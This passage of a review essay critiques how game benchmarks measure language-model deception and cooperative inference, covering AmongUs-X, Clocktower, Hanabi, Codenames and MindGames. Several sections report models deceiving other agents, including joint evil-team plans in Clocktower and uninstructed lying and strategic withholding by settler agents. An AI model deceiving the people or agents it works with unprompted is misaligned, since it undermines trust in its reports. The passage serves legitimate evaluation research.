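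The results also seem to reverse Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's finding, but the two studies measured different things. Among models with public weights, average detection skill rose from 0.80 for the smallest to 0.83 for the largest, while deceptive efficacy fell from −0.05 to −0.10. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that reasoning models won more often as impostors, which could be true even if those models made crewmates more suspicious at every meeting.

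### How far the AmongUs-X result holds

A lie can work and still receive a negative efficacy score. Crewmates share information at a meeting, so their suspicion of the real impostor would tend to rise even if nobody lied. Suppose it would have risen from 0.3 to 0.8 if the impostor had said nothing useful, but a clever alibi holds it to 0.4. The lie prevented most of the rise, but its score is −0.1. A fairer test would replay the meeting with neutral statements in place of the impostor's and compare the crewmates' final suspicions.

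Self-play also distorts the scores because the impostor has to fool copies of itself. A model that is good at detecting impostors therefore looks worse at lying. Across the 21 models, the correlation between detection skill and deceptive efficacy was −0.75. Gemma-4-31B, for instance, had the lowest efficacy but one of the highest detection scores.

The same distortion affects how efficacy relates to winning. Mirakhor describes that relationship in self-play as essentially flat, but the thesis's table gives a correlation of 0.65 between efficacy and impostor win rate. Much of this correlation probably arises because impostors playing against poor detectors both win more and attract less suspicion. Holding detection skill constant reduces it to about 0.16. This supports Mirakhor's view that persuasion contributes little to winning, though it is a rough calculation from 21 models.

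Cross-play avoids this problem, but 20 models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. Mirakhor gives a 95% interval of −0.10 to 0.42 for the correlation of 0.22, which reflects variation between games and meetings but not the choice of models. A standard interval for 20 models would run from about −0.25 to 0.60. The efficacy scores also lie close together, which makes a real relationship harder to detect. The small DeepSeek model's efficacy had a standard deviation of 0.15 across meetings, almost as large as the range between models in self-play.

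The overall correlation between impostor rating and efficacy also hides differences between set-ups. With one impostor, the correlation was 0.36 against four crewmates and 0.48 against five. With two impostors, it was 0.07 and 0.33 respectively. In both one-impostor set-ups, efficacy correlated with the ratings at least as strongly as objective viability did. Mirakhor's statement that ratings "miss impostor deception entirely" is therefore too strong.

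Objective viability is also a poor rival explanation because it partly restates the result. An impostor that kills many crewmates and survives has usually won. The metric doesn't measure how the impostor survived, and one way to survive is to persuade the others not to eject it.

The crewmate correlation of 0.81 may be inflated by uneven matchups. Only 37 of the 190 possible pairs of models played each other, so some models had easier opponents than others. A crew that faces clumsy impostors will identify them more accurately and win more often, which would raise the correlation. Bradley–Terry ratings account for opponents' strength, and using them lowers the correlation to 0.44.

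The simulator also intervenes on both sides. After a kill, it gives the impostor a false alibi, and before each meeting it offers the impostor a choice of three lies: a safe alibi, an accusation against a crewmate, or a false sighting of the victim. A separate statement checker rejects statements in which impostors give themselves away. Mirakhor added these aids because impostors had been confessing to murders or failing to give a usable alibi. With the checker on, the share of impostors' statements containing a deceptive alibi rose from 17.8% to 54.6%.

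The benchmark therefore measures how well a model chooses and delivers a lie more than how well it invents one. The simulator also checks players' claims about where they were and can add the label "LIE DETECTED" to the listeners' instructions, so it may expose an impostor for using the alibi it supplied. Mirakhor does not report efficacy without these labels, so how much they contribute to the negative scores is unknown.

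All of this depends on whether the stated suspicions are accurate. Mirakhor reports that they were well calibrated in cross-play, meaning that about 70% of the players given a probability of 0.7 were impostors. But in the plots for several commercial models, only 4% to 6% of the judged players overall were impostors. The share can't be lower than 20% in these games, since a crewmate judges at most five others when there is one impostor. Something is probably wrong with the data behind those plots.

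The self-play data have plausible shares of impostors, but the models' beliefs are less accurate. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies ranged from about 0.02 to 0.18, depending on the model. The two ways of measuring a belief had a correlation of only 0.34 across 78,838 judgments. Some of these errors will cancel out when Mirakhor subtracts one answer from another, but an efficacy score of −0.02 or −0.03 still means very little.

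AmongUs-X is good evidence that an impostor rating is not a deception score, but much weaker evidence that the models can't deceive or that deception doesn't help them win.

### Joint deceptions in Clocktower Bench

Later models have carried out more elaborate deceptions in Blood on the Clocktower. The evil players know one another, and one of them, the Demon, kills somebody each night. The good players win by executing the Demon. Every player's role also has a special power, and some powers produce false information, so honest players can contradict one another.

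In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games in which each team consisted of copies of a single model. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, finished about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That gap corresponds to GPT-6 Astra winning about 92% of the games between them.

In one game, Astra's evil team faced Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil. An evil teammate whose power would still work after he died privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them used a power to confirm that he had been evil. This made the Demon's clue look genuine. The Demon became the most trusted player, and evil won.

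In another game, Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6. One of the good players was the Saint, whose execution would make the evil team win. The good players had correctly identified the Demon, but one evil player had the power to become the new Demon if he died. She joined the accusers and argued that if the game continued after the execution, the Saint must have been lying and should be executed next, and the Saint agreed.

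These plays expose gaps in every measure. When the second Demon's heir shouted "He's the Demon!", she was telling the truth, so she would score as honest on a count of false statements. The teammate who volunteered for execution would score poorly on deceptive efficacy, which counts only suspicion of the speaker, because suspicion of him rose until he died. His plan succeeded because suspicion of the Demon fell. To capture this, researchers would have to measure how each player's words change suspicion of the whole team.

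Patel chose these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how often such plans succeed. The 430-point gap could also come from better detection or logic, so it doesn't measure how much better Astra had become at deceiving. Still, the two games show models from the second half of 2026 planning deceptions together and adjusting them to what their opponents believe. The newest models in AmongUs-X, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are older than these, so Mirakhor's negative scores don't establish a limit on what current models can do.

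### When agents can stay silent

The rules of a test also affect which kinds of deception it can record. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues) has each agent state a private intention, make a public announcement and then act. Comparing the three steps shows whether an agent that broke its word had planned to. But in a game built around announcements, an agent that wants to mislead others usually has to make a false one.

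In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues used a looser set-up, in which copies of GPT-5.4 gathered resources for a settlement and could send any message or none. The agents' instructions did not mention deception or strategy. The researchers varied whether the agents' goals agreed, conflicted or were mixed, and recorded 6,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round.

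Agents with shared goals deceived the most, in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for competing agents and 19.31% for mixed groups. This looks odd partly because the competing agents often stopped talking and hoarded resources instead. Counting deception per opportunity to speak made the gap between shared and competing goals much larger.

The choice of denominator affects how deceptive an agent appears. Suppose two agents play ten rounds. The first sends a message every round, and three are deceptive. The second sends four messages, and one is deceptive. Their deception rates are 30% and 25% per message, but 30% and 10% per round. The per-round rate makes the second agent look much more honest than the first, although it may have more information to conceal.

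The agents' plans looked very different from their messages. Among competing agents, rounds with planned deception outnumbered rounds with impulsive deception by about four to one, while among agents with shared goals the ratio was roughly reversed. In 61% to 93% of the rounds with planned deception, depending on the group, the agents sent no deceptive message and misled others by withholding information.

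Shi and colleagues conclude that classifying messages one at a time misses this "strategic silence". But the finding comes from a single model, and silence is not always deception. If one settler doesn't mention a food store, the others may simply not know about it, or they may wrongly conclude that the food has run out. Only the second is a false belief, and researchers would have to question the listeners to tell which occurred.

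In AmongUs-X, impostors do face questions, but every living player must also speak once in each of a meeting's three stages. Even an impostor whom nobody suspects therefore has to make three statements, any of which might give it away. Its efficacy might be higher if it could stay silent.

### Ability and willingness to deceive

A low deception score may mean that a model lies badly or that it seldom tries. If success requires an attempt, then

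Rate of successful deception = (share of chances on which it tries) × (share of attempts that succeed).

A model that always tries to deceive and succeeds 20% of the time has the same overall rate of successful deception as one that tries 20% of the time and always succeeds. The first is easy to catch, while the second may go unnoticed for a long time. LieCraft distinguishes them by scoring willingness to deceive and skill at deceiving separately.

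Researchers can also compare a model's behaviour with and without instructions to deceive. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) does this with four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. With instructions, most deceived almost perfectly. Without instructions, all four chose deception over confession every time in one scenario. In another, those that chose to deceive succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts. At least in those two scenarios, the models both could deceive and tended to do so without being told.

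In hidden-role games, the two are harder to separate. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages models from stating falsehoods but does little to prevent vague or incomplete answers. This would explain why Llama 3.2 so rarely lied outright, but they did not test a version without that training. A smaller model might also be vague because it can't produce a convincing lie.

AmongUs-X has the same difficulty. Although the simulator offered lies and rejected confessions, almost half of the impostors' statements contained no deceptive alibi. Some impostors may have been reluctant to lie, while others may have judged a harmless remark safer. An average of their efficacy scores does not distinguish these cases.

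Calculating efficacy only for meetings in which the impostor lied would not solve the problem. A reluctant model might lie only when several players had already accused it, which is when lies are least likely to work. It would seem less able than a model that lies all the time. A better comparison would put both models in the same situations, once with only the rules and once with an explicit statement that bluffing is part of the game. If a model's score rises sharply with the statement, the model was probably reluctant to lie without it.

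Another approach is to look for the intention to deceive inside the model. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) on honest and dishonest text, then applied them to the model Phi-4 while it played Among Us. The best probe scored a deceptive output higher than a non-deceptive one 99% of the time. But nearly all the deceptive outputs came from impostors, so the probe may have detected the role instead of the intention.

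Even a good measure of a model's willingness to lie in a game may not apply outside it. A person who bluffs at poker is not necessarily dishonest at work, because everyone at the table has agreed to the bluffing. For the same reason, a model's readiness to lie as an impostor is weak evidence that it would lie to a customer. Shi and colleagues' settlers are better evidence, because nobody had told them they were playing a game of deception.

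## Cooperative inference: giving and reading signals with a partner

A woman asks her housemate whether there is any milk, and he replies, "The shop is open until ten." Although he mentions only the shop, she learns that there is no milk, because a housemate who wanted to help would have mentioned any that was left. To work this out, she has to assume that he chose the remark to be useful to her, not just know what he believes about opening hours.

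The assumption that a speaker is trying to help is safe only when both people want the same thing. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) sets out this condition for teams whose members each know something the others don't. A poker player who took an opponent's remarks as helpful hints would soon lose money. A test of cooperative inference therefore gives both agents the same goal and checks whether they infer more from a signal than its literal meaning.

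### The rational speech act model

*Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes the standard mathematical account of this reasoning, the rational speech act model, which has three steps. A literal listener considers everything a word is true of. A speaker favours words that would lead the literal listener to the intended meaning. A pragmatic listener then infers which meaning would have made such a speaker choose the word.

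For a word w and a meaning m, where P(m) is the probability of m before anyone speaks:

Literal listener: L₀(m | w) ∝ P(m) if w is true of m, and 0 otherwise

Speaker: S(w | m) ∝ L₀(m | w)

Pragmatic listener: L₁(m | w) ∝ P(m) × S(w | m)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values on the right still need rescaling to add up to 1.

Suppose the speaker has one of three equally likely faces in mind and can say only "glasses" or "hat". The first face has glasses, the second has glasses and a hat, and the third has neither.

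| Face | Literal listener, after "glasses" | Literal listener, after "hat" | Chance that the speaker says "glasses" | Pragmatic listener, after "glasses" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses only | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Glasses and hat | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

If the speaker means the face with the hat, a literal listener would pick it with probability 1/2 on hearing "glasses" and 1 on hearing "hat". The speaker chooses words in proportion to these probabilities, and so says "glasses" one time in three. A speaker who means the other face with glasses can only say "glasses". A pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" therefore gives the glasses-only face a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4, because a speaker who meant the face with the hat would probably have said "hat".

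Only part of the rise from 1/2 to 3/4 depends on the speaker being helpful. A speaker who chose at random between true words would say "glasses" half the time for the face with the hat, which alone would raise the probability to 2/3. A speaker who had to tell the truth but wanted the listener to guess wrong would always say "glasses" for that face, and the probability would stay at 1/2.

Fuller versions of the model penalize long or awkward words and let the listener be unsure what kind of speaker it has. Lupu and colleagues describe Decrypto in these terms.

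Tests can be based directly on the model. In a game from *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the speaker reveals one feature of a target object each turn, and the listener replies with the objects it still considers possible. The pair succeeds when only the target is left and fails if the listener rules it out. Good partners need fewer turns, because a listener who considers why the speaker chose a feature can rule out more objects at once.

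*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests models on giving clues for points on a scale, such as a point near the hot end of a scale from cold to hot. In one version, a program scores each of 32 possible clues by multiplying the probability that the model would give the clue by the probability that the same model, as a listener, would find the target from it. Suppose the model would say "coffee" 40% of the time, but as a listener would find the target from that clue only 20% of the time. For "soup", the figures are 10% and 90%. The products are 0.08 and 0.09, so "soup" becomes slightly more likely than "coffee".

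### Hints in Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game for two to five people in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The 50 cards come in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5. The team builds one stack per colour in ascending order and scores a point for each card added to a stack, up to 25.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. A hint identifies every card of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. The team regains a token when a player discards a card or completes a stack, and loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit. The game ends when the team loses its last life or completes every stack, or after one final round once the last card has been drawn.

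Because hints are scarce, players expect them to imply more than they literally state. Suppose nobody has played a card yet, and Ben tells Ana that one of her cards is red. The card could be any red number, but Ben would gain little by using a token on a card she can't use, so it is probably a red 1, and she should play it.

*LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) scores both the model that gives a hint and the partner that receives it. The model giving the hint writes down its reason and how it expects its partner to interpret the hint. The partner writes down its actual interpretation. After the game, another language model compares these statements. The partner's score for reading hints depends on how well its interpretation matches the reason, and the hint-giver's score for anticipating its partner depends on how well that interpretation matches the expectation.

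Fourteen models each played in teams of five copies of themselves. All of them were better at reading hints than at anticipating how a partner would read them. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 87 out of 100 for reading and 68 for anticipation, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 62 and 21. Reading scores correlated with game scores at 0.76, and anticipation scores at 0.58. Liang and colleagues conclude that reading a partner accurately matters more for successful teamwork than anticipating how the partner will read a hint, but with 14 models a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Vague reasons such as "to help the team" are also easy to match, which weakens the comparison of statements.

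Comparing how well a model gives and reads signals is fairer when both are tested on the same material. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) does this outside games, testing each model as a speaker and as a listener on identical items.

### Separating hints from bookkeeping

A Hanabi player also has to remember what each player knows about their own cards, and a model that loses track will play badly even if it interprets hints well. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of this tracking the models had to do. It tested 17 models in 40 games each, in teams of two to five copies of the same model.

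With a minimal prompt, models that reason at length before answering generally scored over 13 points, and the others scored under 10. A second prompt listed what each card could still be, gave strategy advice and asked for probabilities. It helped nearly all the reasoning models but made all but one of the others play worse. The best models averaged 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players.

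In a third version, four of the best models had to keep their own notes on what each player knew. Compared with the second version, o3 lost about 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 each. A sizeable part of a Hanabi score therefore reflects memory. Even when the deductions are supplied, the score still depends on how much risk a model takes. Gemini 2.5 Pro played aggressively until it had lost two lives, and sometimes then lost the third. These are all 2025 models, so newer ones may not fall short of people in the same way.

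Hanabi scores also vary widely between benchmarks. In two-player games, DeepSeek-R1 scored 6 points in the earlier SPIN-Bench but 14.2 in Ramesh and colleagues' tests. Its five-player average in LLM-Hanabi, converted to the usual scale, was 7.5. A Hanabi score is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt and rules.

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) separates the skills by asking three questions about each of 66 situations, chosen by hand from four cooperative games. In one game, Overcooked, two cooks make onion soup together. In one situation from this game, the tested model controls one cook while the other is about to put the third and last onion in the pot.

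The first question tests understanding of the environment, such as how many onions are in the pot. The second covers what the partner intends or needs, and the third covers the best next action, such as fetching a plate. A model that gets only the third question wrong can identify the state of the environment and what its partner intends or needs, but can't use this information to form a joint plan.

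GPT-4-turbo, the best model at the time, answered over 80% of the environment questions correctly and did well on the questions about the partner. It chose the best action less than 40% of the time, and some open models did worse than chance. With 66 questions of each kind, the margin of error for that 40% is about 12 points, so the drop from the environment questions to the action questions is clear. But the researchers picked unusually tricky situations, so the low score doesn't mean the model usually plays badly.

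In complete games of Overcooked, where everything is visible, GPT-4-turbo roughly matched agents trained specially for the game. In Hanabi, it averaged 13.3 points, compared with about 24 for specially trained agents. Agashe and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the need to think about a partner's beliefs and intentions.

The researchers' own follow-up tests suggest that simple mistakes mattered at least as much. GPT-4-turbo's average fell by 3 points, from 13.3 to 10.3, when they removed a step in which it interpreted its partner's behaviour before moving. It fell by another 6 points, to 4.3, when they also removed a final check for disastrous moves.

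### Choosing the same word without communicating

The Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task, the matching game by Rocca and colleagues, allows no hints. Its name refers to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people make matching choices without communicating. Each model receives a profession and a list of four words, and the pair wins if both choose the same word.

In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what each player knows about the other:

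| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It is connected with both professions |
| The tailor knows about the surgeon, but not the reverse | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It favours neither profession |

The instructions also tell each player what the other knows about this arrangement. For example, the surgeon learns that the unidentified partner knows he is a surgeon.

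Fourteen models each played 90 games with copies of themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly all the games where at least one player knew the other's profession. Most other models did so in fewer than half of the games where both players knew, and in about 20% to 30% of those where only one did. The usual mistake was for the tailor to choose "fabric" or "stitches", even though the surgeon didn't know the other player was a tailor. When neither player knew, most models succeeded in only 10% to 30% of games, even with a prompt to consider the other player's knowledge. Without that prompt, nearly all of them failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly.

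The models' written reasoning also shows that a model can succeed at belief attribution and still fail at cooperative inference. Rocca and colleagues found many failed games in which the models correctly described what both players knew but didn't work out which word that knowledge made the obvious choice.

There are two reasons to be cautious about Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead. The same model wrote the scenarios, so it may have done well partly because they reflect its own associations between words and professions. Each combination of knowledge and prompt also covers only ten scenarios.

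The players are told only to choose the same word, but the scoring is stricter. The researchers gave each player the list in a different order, so two copies of a model can't succeed by both picking the first word. They could still match every time by choosing the first word alphabetically. The benchmark would count most of these matches as accidental, although following the same rule without communicating is a valid way to coordinate. In the tailor and surgeon scenario, the rule would also produce the expected word, "bicycle", when neither player knows the other's profession.

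### Private conventions

Hanabi agents that train together develop private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which hinting "blue" tells a partner to play the first card from the left, even if that card is red. Once both agents have learned the code, neither has to work out why the other gave the hint, so a high score shows that they share a code, not that they can infer intentions.

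Mirakhor's BEACON project, a separate part of the thesis that introduced AmongUs-X, tests how well such agents play with strangers. The agents are small programs trained specifically for Hanabi, not language models. The table gives average scores out of 25 for two-player games:

| Training method | With copies | With separate training runs of the same method | With agents trained by other methods |
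|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, which learns by playing with copies | 24.0 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| Imitation of recorded expert games | 23.0 | 22.9 | 1.5 |
| Other-Play, which discourages arbitrary codes | 24.1 | 21.8 | 11.8 |
| Off-Belief Learning, which aims to avoid private conventions | 24.1 | 23.8 | 4.4 |
| BEACON | 24.2 | 24.2 | 13.5 |

The scores with copies are almost identical and do not reflect the differences in the other columns. Agents that score higher with copies of themselves can even score lower with other partners. Mirakhor collected games from 12 training runs at each of two skill levels. Medium-level agents averaged 17.9 points with copies and 3.2 with agents from other runs, while experts averaged 23.0 and 1.8.

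BEACON is designed to avoid committing to one code. It sorts recorded games into groups with similar styles of play and trains a specialist on each group, penalizing specialists that behave alike. It then trains one more agent to play well with all of them. As that agent continues to learn from new games, BEACON also simulates how different specialists might have continued from the same position. When paired with agents trained by other methods, the agent scored 13.5 with these simulations and 11.2 without them.

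Even BEACON loses over 10 points with unfamiliar programs, but that loss is a poor guide to how well it would play with people. Thirty members of a board-game club who had never played Hanabi played three games each with BEACON, Off-Belief Learning and SAD. They averaged 17.5, 17.0 and 2.1 points respectively, and the difference between the first two could easily be chance. Off-Belief Learning was a good partner for beginners despite scoring only 4.4 with other programs. Some of those programs probably used codes that no new partner could have followed.

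Language models seem less prone to this problem. In tests by Agashe and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.7 points when paired with a copy of itself, and 15.0 and 12.0 when paired with two versions of Off-Belief Learning. SAD's average fell from 23.7 with a copy of itself to 11.3 and 8.0 with the same two partners. Each average comes from only three games. Ramesh and colleagues found that replacing one of five copies of o4-mini with the stronger Grok-3-mini raised the team's score by about 1.7 points.

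A likely reason is that language models use hints in ways familiar from ordinary language and published advice on Hanabi. But compatibility with strangers doesn't prove cooperative inference, because two players who took every hint literally would also be compatible, and both would miss Ben's suggestion that Ana play her red card.

### Copies and strangers in Codenames

Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval (2024), in *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*, compared language models with older programs based on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. In the one-team version of the game, a pair's score is the number of turns it takes to find all its words, so lower scores are better. A pair that picks the assassin scores 25.

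Four language models and three word-vector programs played 100 games in every combination within their own group. These are the average scores, with the share of games lost in brackets:

| Type of player | With a copy | With a different player of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 10.5 (15%) | 10.9 (17%) |
| Word-vector programs | 5.9 (0%) | 9.6 (14%) |

The word-vector programs never lost when paired with a copy of themselves, and they beat o1-preview, the best language model in the study, which averaged 8.4 with a copy. With a different partner, most of that advantage disappeared. Their average of 9.6 with different partners also makes them look better than they are, because one program combines the vectors of the other two and plays almost perfectly with one of those two. Without those pairings, the average is 11.6.

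*Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy* (2024) explains how such programs choose clues. The spymaster looks for the clue that would lead a guesser with the same vectors to the most words. This is close to what the speaker does in the rational speech act model, since the program anticipates how its listener will respond, but it can only do this for a guesser with the same vectors.

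The language models' scores also depend on how much risk they take. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's clues covered 2.0 words on average, and Llama 3.1's covered 1.3. When playing with copies of themselves, Claude lost 22% of its games and Llama only 8%, but in the games they didn't lose, Claude finished in 7.1 turns and Llama in 8.9. The average number of turns favours cautious play because a loss counts as 25 turns.

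Testing every combination of partners also lets researchers score clue-giving and guessing separately. Averaged over all its partners, Gemini 1.5 was the best of the four language models at guessing, with 10.3 turns, but third at giving clues, with 10.9. These gaps are too small to establish a real difference between the models, but the method would work with more games.

### What partners already share

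Differences in vocabulary can be mistaken for differences in cooperative inference. Stephenson and colleagues couldn't reliably pair language models with word-vector programs because the programs didn't recognise some of the models' clues. A guesser without "baroque" in its vocabulary will fail on that clue however well it reasons about its partner. Designers can reduce this problem by restricting clues to words in both players' vocabularies. They also need to count illegal clues separately, because rule-breaking affected the Codenames results in *MindGames* too.

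Shared training data is harder to remove. Mirakhor's imitation agents trained separately but played well together because they had learned the same conventions from the same recorded games. Mirakhor checks for this effect by pairing agents trained on different sets of recorded games. Language models from different companies are also trained on much of the same text, so they are not entirely unfamiliar partners when they play each other. Pairing large language models trained on different data is hard, which makes games with people especially valuable.

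People also rely on common associations when they give clues, so shared knowledge isn't a flaw in itself. A woman whose partner is a surgeon can use medical clues with him that she would avoid with a stranger. A benchmark should test whether a model likewise adjusts its clues when it learns that its partner knows less.

Two copies of a model share everything except what the game tells them, so they may agree without considering each other. If asked separately to name a city, both might say "Paris" because the model usually gives that answer. LLM-Hanabi, the Schelling task and the main experiments by Ramesh and colleagues all use copies, so their scores may be too high.

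One check is to change the words the speaker can use. In the example with the faces, if the listener knows that the speaker isn't allowed to say "hat", then "glasses" is the only possible word for both faces with glasses, so the probability of the glasses-only face should fall from 3/4 to 1/2. A model that has only learned to associate "glasses" with a face that has nothing else on it will still favour that face. Telling the listener that a truthful speaker wants it to guess wrong should have the same effect. Two copies of a model with the same habits would pass an ordinary game, but they would fail these checks unless they took the speaker's options and goals into account.

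## Benchmark suites that give each demand its own game or metric

Designers can score several demands in one suite in three ways. They can use a different game for each demand, with a Codenames rating, for example, serving as the score for cooperative inference. They can have models play the same games and calculate a separate metric for each demand, as AmongUs-X does within Among Us. Or they can record what players did, thought and said, and label the transcripts afterwards.

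### MindGames and its four games

*MindGames* is the main example of a suite with a game for each demand. Its organisers chose games that differ in what information the players have and how far their interests agree.

| Game | Information | Incentives | What the game stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | Troop allocations stay hidden until both players commit; no messages | Opposed | Opponent modelling |
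| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Public chat, then private choices | Mixed | Building trust and spotting betrayal |
| Codenames | Only the spymasters know which words belong to which team | Shared within a team, opposed between teams | Cooperative inference |
| Secret Mafia | Roles are secret; the mafia confer privately at night | Shared within a side, opposed between sides | Sustained deception |

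Belief attribution is one of the four demands the organisers set out to test, but it has no game of its own. They associate it with hidden information, which several of the games involve, so there is no score for how well an agent works out what others believe.

The labels are also somewhat flexible. The NeurIPS competition page, *The MindGames Challenge*, lists modelling beliefs, detecting deception, coordinating under uncertainty and planning. The later paper replaces detecting deception and planning with opponent modelling and deceiving. Secret Mafia could represent either deceiving or detecting deception, because every agent plays both sides.

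The 2025 competition drew 944 agents from 76 teams and produced a public record of 29,571 games. Teams could revise their agents during an open stage from July to October. The final stage used frozen agents and new ratings and accounts for 4,264 of the games. Secret Mafia formed one track, and the other three games formed the Generalization Track. Each track had one division for agents built on open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and another with no size limit.

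### Three games in one ranking

An agent's score in the Generalization Track is the average of its TrueSkill ratings in the three games. These are the ratings of the five ranked teams in the small-model division:

| Team | Colonel Blotto | Prisoner's dilemma | Codenames | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 36.8 | 39.3 | 26.6 | 34.2 |
| STARS | 31.8 | 25.1 | 23.5 | 26.8 |
| RLGaming | 29.8 | 19.3 | 28.2 | 25.8 |
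| Corleone | 17.4 | 29.0 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
| Odyssean | 5.5 | 18.9 | 25.5 | 16.6 |

STARS came second overall despite having the lowest Codenames rating. RLGaming had the highest Codenames rating but came fourth in the prisoner's dilemma.

Codenames counts for a third of the average but has almost no influence on the ranking, because its ratings lie within 5 points of each other, while those for Colonel Blotto differ by up to 31. Leaving Codenames out would not change the order of the five teams. If the organisers had rescaled each game's ratings to the same spread before averaging them, STARS would have fallen from second to fourth. However, rescaling also magnifies chance differences, and each Codenames rating has an uncertainty of 1.5 to 2 points, a large share of the 5-point range.

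### Broken rules

The organisers also checked how often final-stage games contained an invalid action. The rates varied greatly, partly because the simulator handles errors differently in each game.

| Game | Games with an error | What the simulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | Replaces an invalid choice with "cooperate" |
| Colonel Blotto | 8.5% | Allows one retry, then awards the match to the opponent |
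| Codenames | 38.6% | Ends the game after an illegal clue |
| Secret Mafia | 50.3% | Corrects invalid detective and doctor actions; removes a player who casts two invalid votes in a row |

Agents had improved since the open stage, when the rates were 85.4% for Codenames, 77.9% for Secret Mafia and 16.5% for Colonel Blotto. In the final stage, every recorded Codenames error was an illegal clue that gave away a secret word. The Secret Mafia errors included 45 attempts to protect an eliminated player.

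Agents may have given invalid answers in the prisoner's dilemma despite the 0% figure. An agent that tries to defect but gets the format wrong looks more trusting than it is and may lose points as a result.

Colonel Blotto has a low error rate overall, but errors still distort some of its ratings. Odyssean forfeited 77 of its 79 games through invalid answers, so its rating of 5.5 mostly measures formatting rather than opponent modelling. Corleone benefited most from opponents' forfeits, which accounted for 71 of its 73 wins in 183 games. It won only two of the other 112 games.

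### The error-survival confound

In Secret Mafia, the problem affected even the top-ranked agents. RLGaming, the leader in the small-model division, made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while another player made one in 129 of them. The runner-up, Tungsten, made errors in 10 of its 132 games, and other players made them in 131. The organisers call this an error-survival confound, meaning that an agent can rise in the ranking by staying in the game while others make mistakes, whether or not it is good at deception or deduction.

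Suppose a game of Secret Mafia starts with two mafia and four villagers, including the detective and the doctor. The mafia kill one villager on the first night. The next day, another villager casts two invalid votes in a row, and the simulator removes that player. This leaves two mafia and two villagers, so the mafia win without having deceived anyone. Among the top agents, games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 turns for a normal game.

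Of the 129 RLGaming games with an error, 61 ended because of an opponent's mistake. In the other 68, the simulator typically corrected an invalid action by the detective or doctor and play continued. Those games are still not clean tests of deduction, because the detective may have learned nothing useful from an invalid action.

A few error-prone agents can spoil almost every game in a small pool. The small-model division had seven ranked agents and each game needs six players, so nearly every game would have included Phoenix, which made errors in 111 of its 132 games. This also explains why errors occurred in the leaders' games so much more often than the 50.3% average for both divisions.

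The confound may also partly explain why agents win more often as mafia. The Codenames roles showed no such advantage, and the organisers conclude that the mafia role is inherently stronger. But villagers outnumber the mafia, so if everyone makes errors equally often, most players removed for invalid votes will be villagers, which helps the mafia. Comparing the roles' win rates in error-free games would show how much of the advantage remains.

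### A rule of thumb and a fixed set of opponents

The organisers suggest two warning signs for any live ranking: more than about 30% of games contain errors, and the median failed game ends before half the expected length. If both are present, they recommend treating the ranking as a measure of robustness to other players' failures. Secret Mafia shows both signs. Codenames exceeds the 30% threshold, but its failed games last longer relative to a normal game, so the organisers regard its ranking as a measure of both skill and rule-following.

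The rule is useful, but it comes from the same four games it is meant to sort. It also depends on the simulator recording errors, so a game that turns every invalid answer into a legal move, as the prisoner's dilemma does, will always pass.

Besides scores for each role, they recommend reporting error-free games separately and counting forfeits by the agent and by its opponents. They also released a fixed set of opponents, the MindGames Reference Set, so developers can test new agents under the same conditions. It has three agents for the Generalization Track and four for Secret Mafia, all from the small-model division. A new agent plays 198 games on a set schedule that balances roles and seats. Only its own rating changes, so it can't gain from a decline in the reference agents' ratings.

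The reference agents for Secret Mafia forfeited between 0% and 9% of their games, so a new agent should gain far fewer easy wins. Codenames remains a problem because STARS, one of the reference agents, gave illegal clues in 17 of its 69 games. Only the spymaster gives clues, so if STARS had that role about half the time, it broke the rules in roughly half of those games. A new agent guesses for STARS in 6 of its 36 Codenames games and would therefore lose about three of them because of STARS's illegal clues.

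The set is also small. Results have a margin of error of 18 percentage points for the 30 Colonel Blotto games and 16 for the 36 Codenames games. The organisers warn that Secret Mafia ratings from so few opponents are only local estimates. A strong model from late 2026 might also beat most of these 2025 agents, and its scores would then reveal little about its remaining weaknesses.

### Several labels for one game

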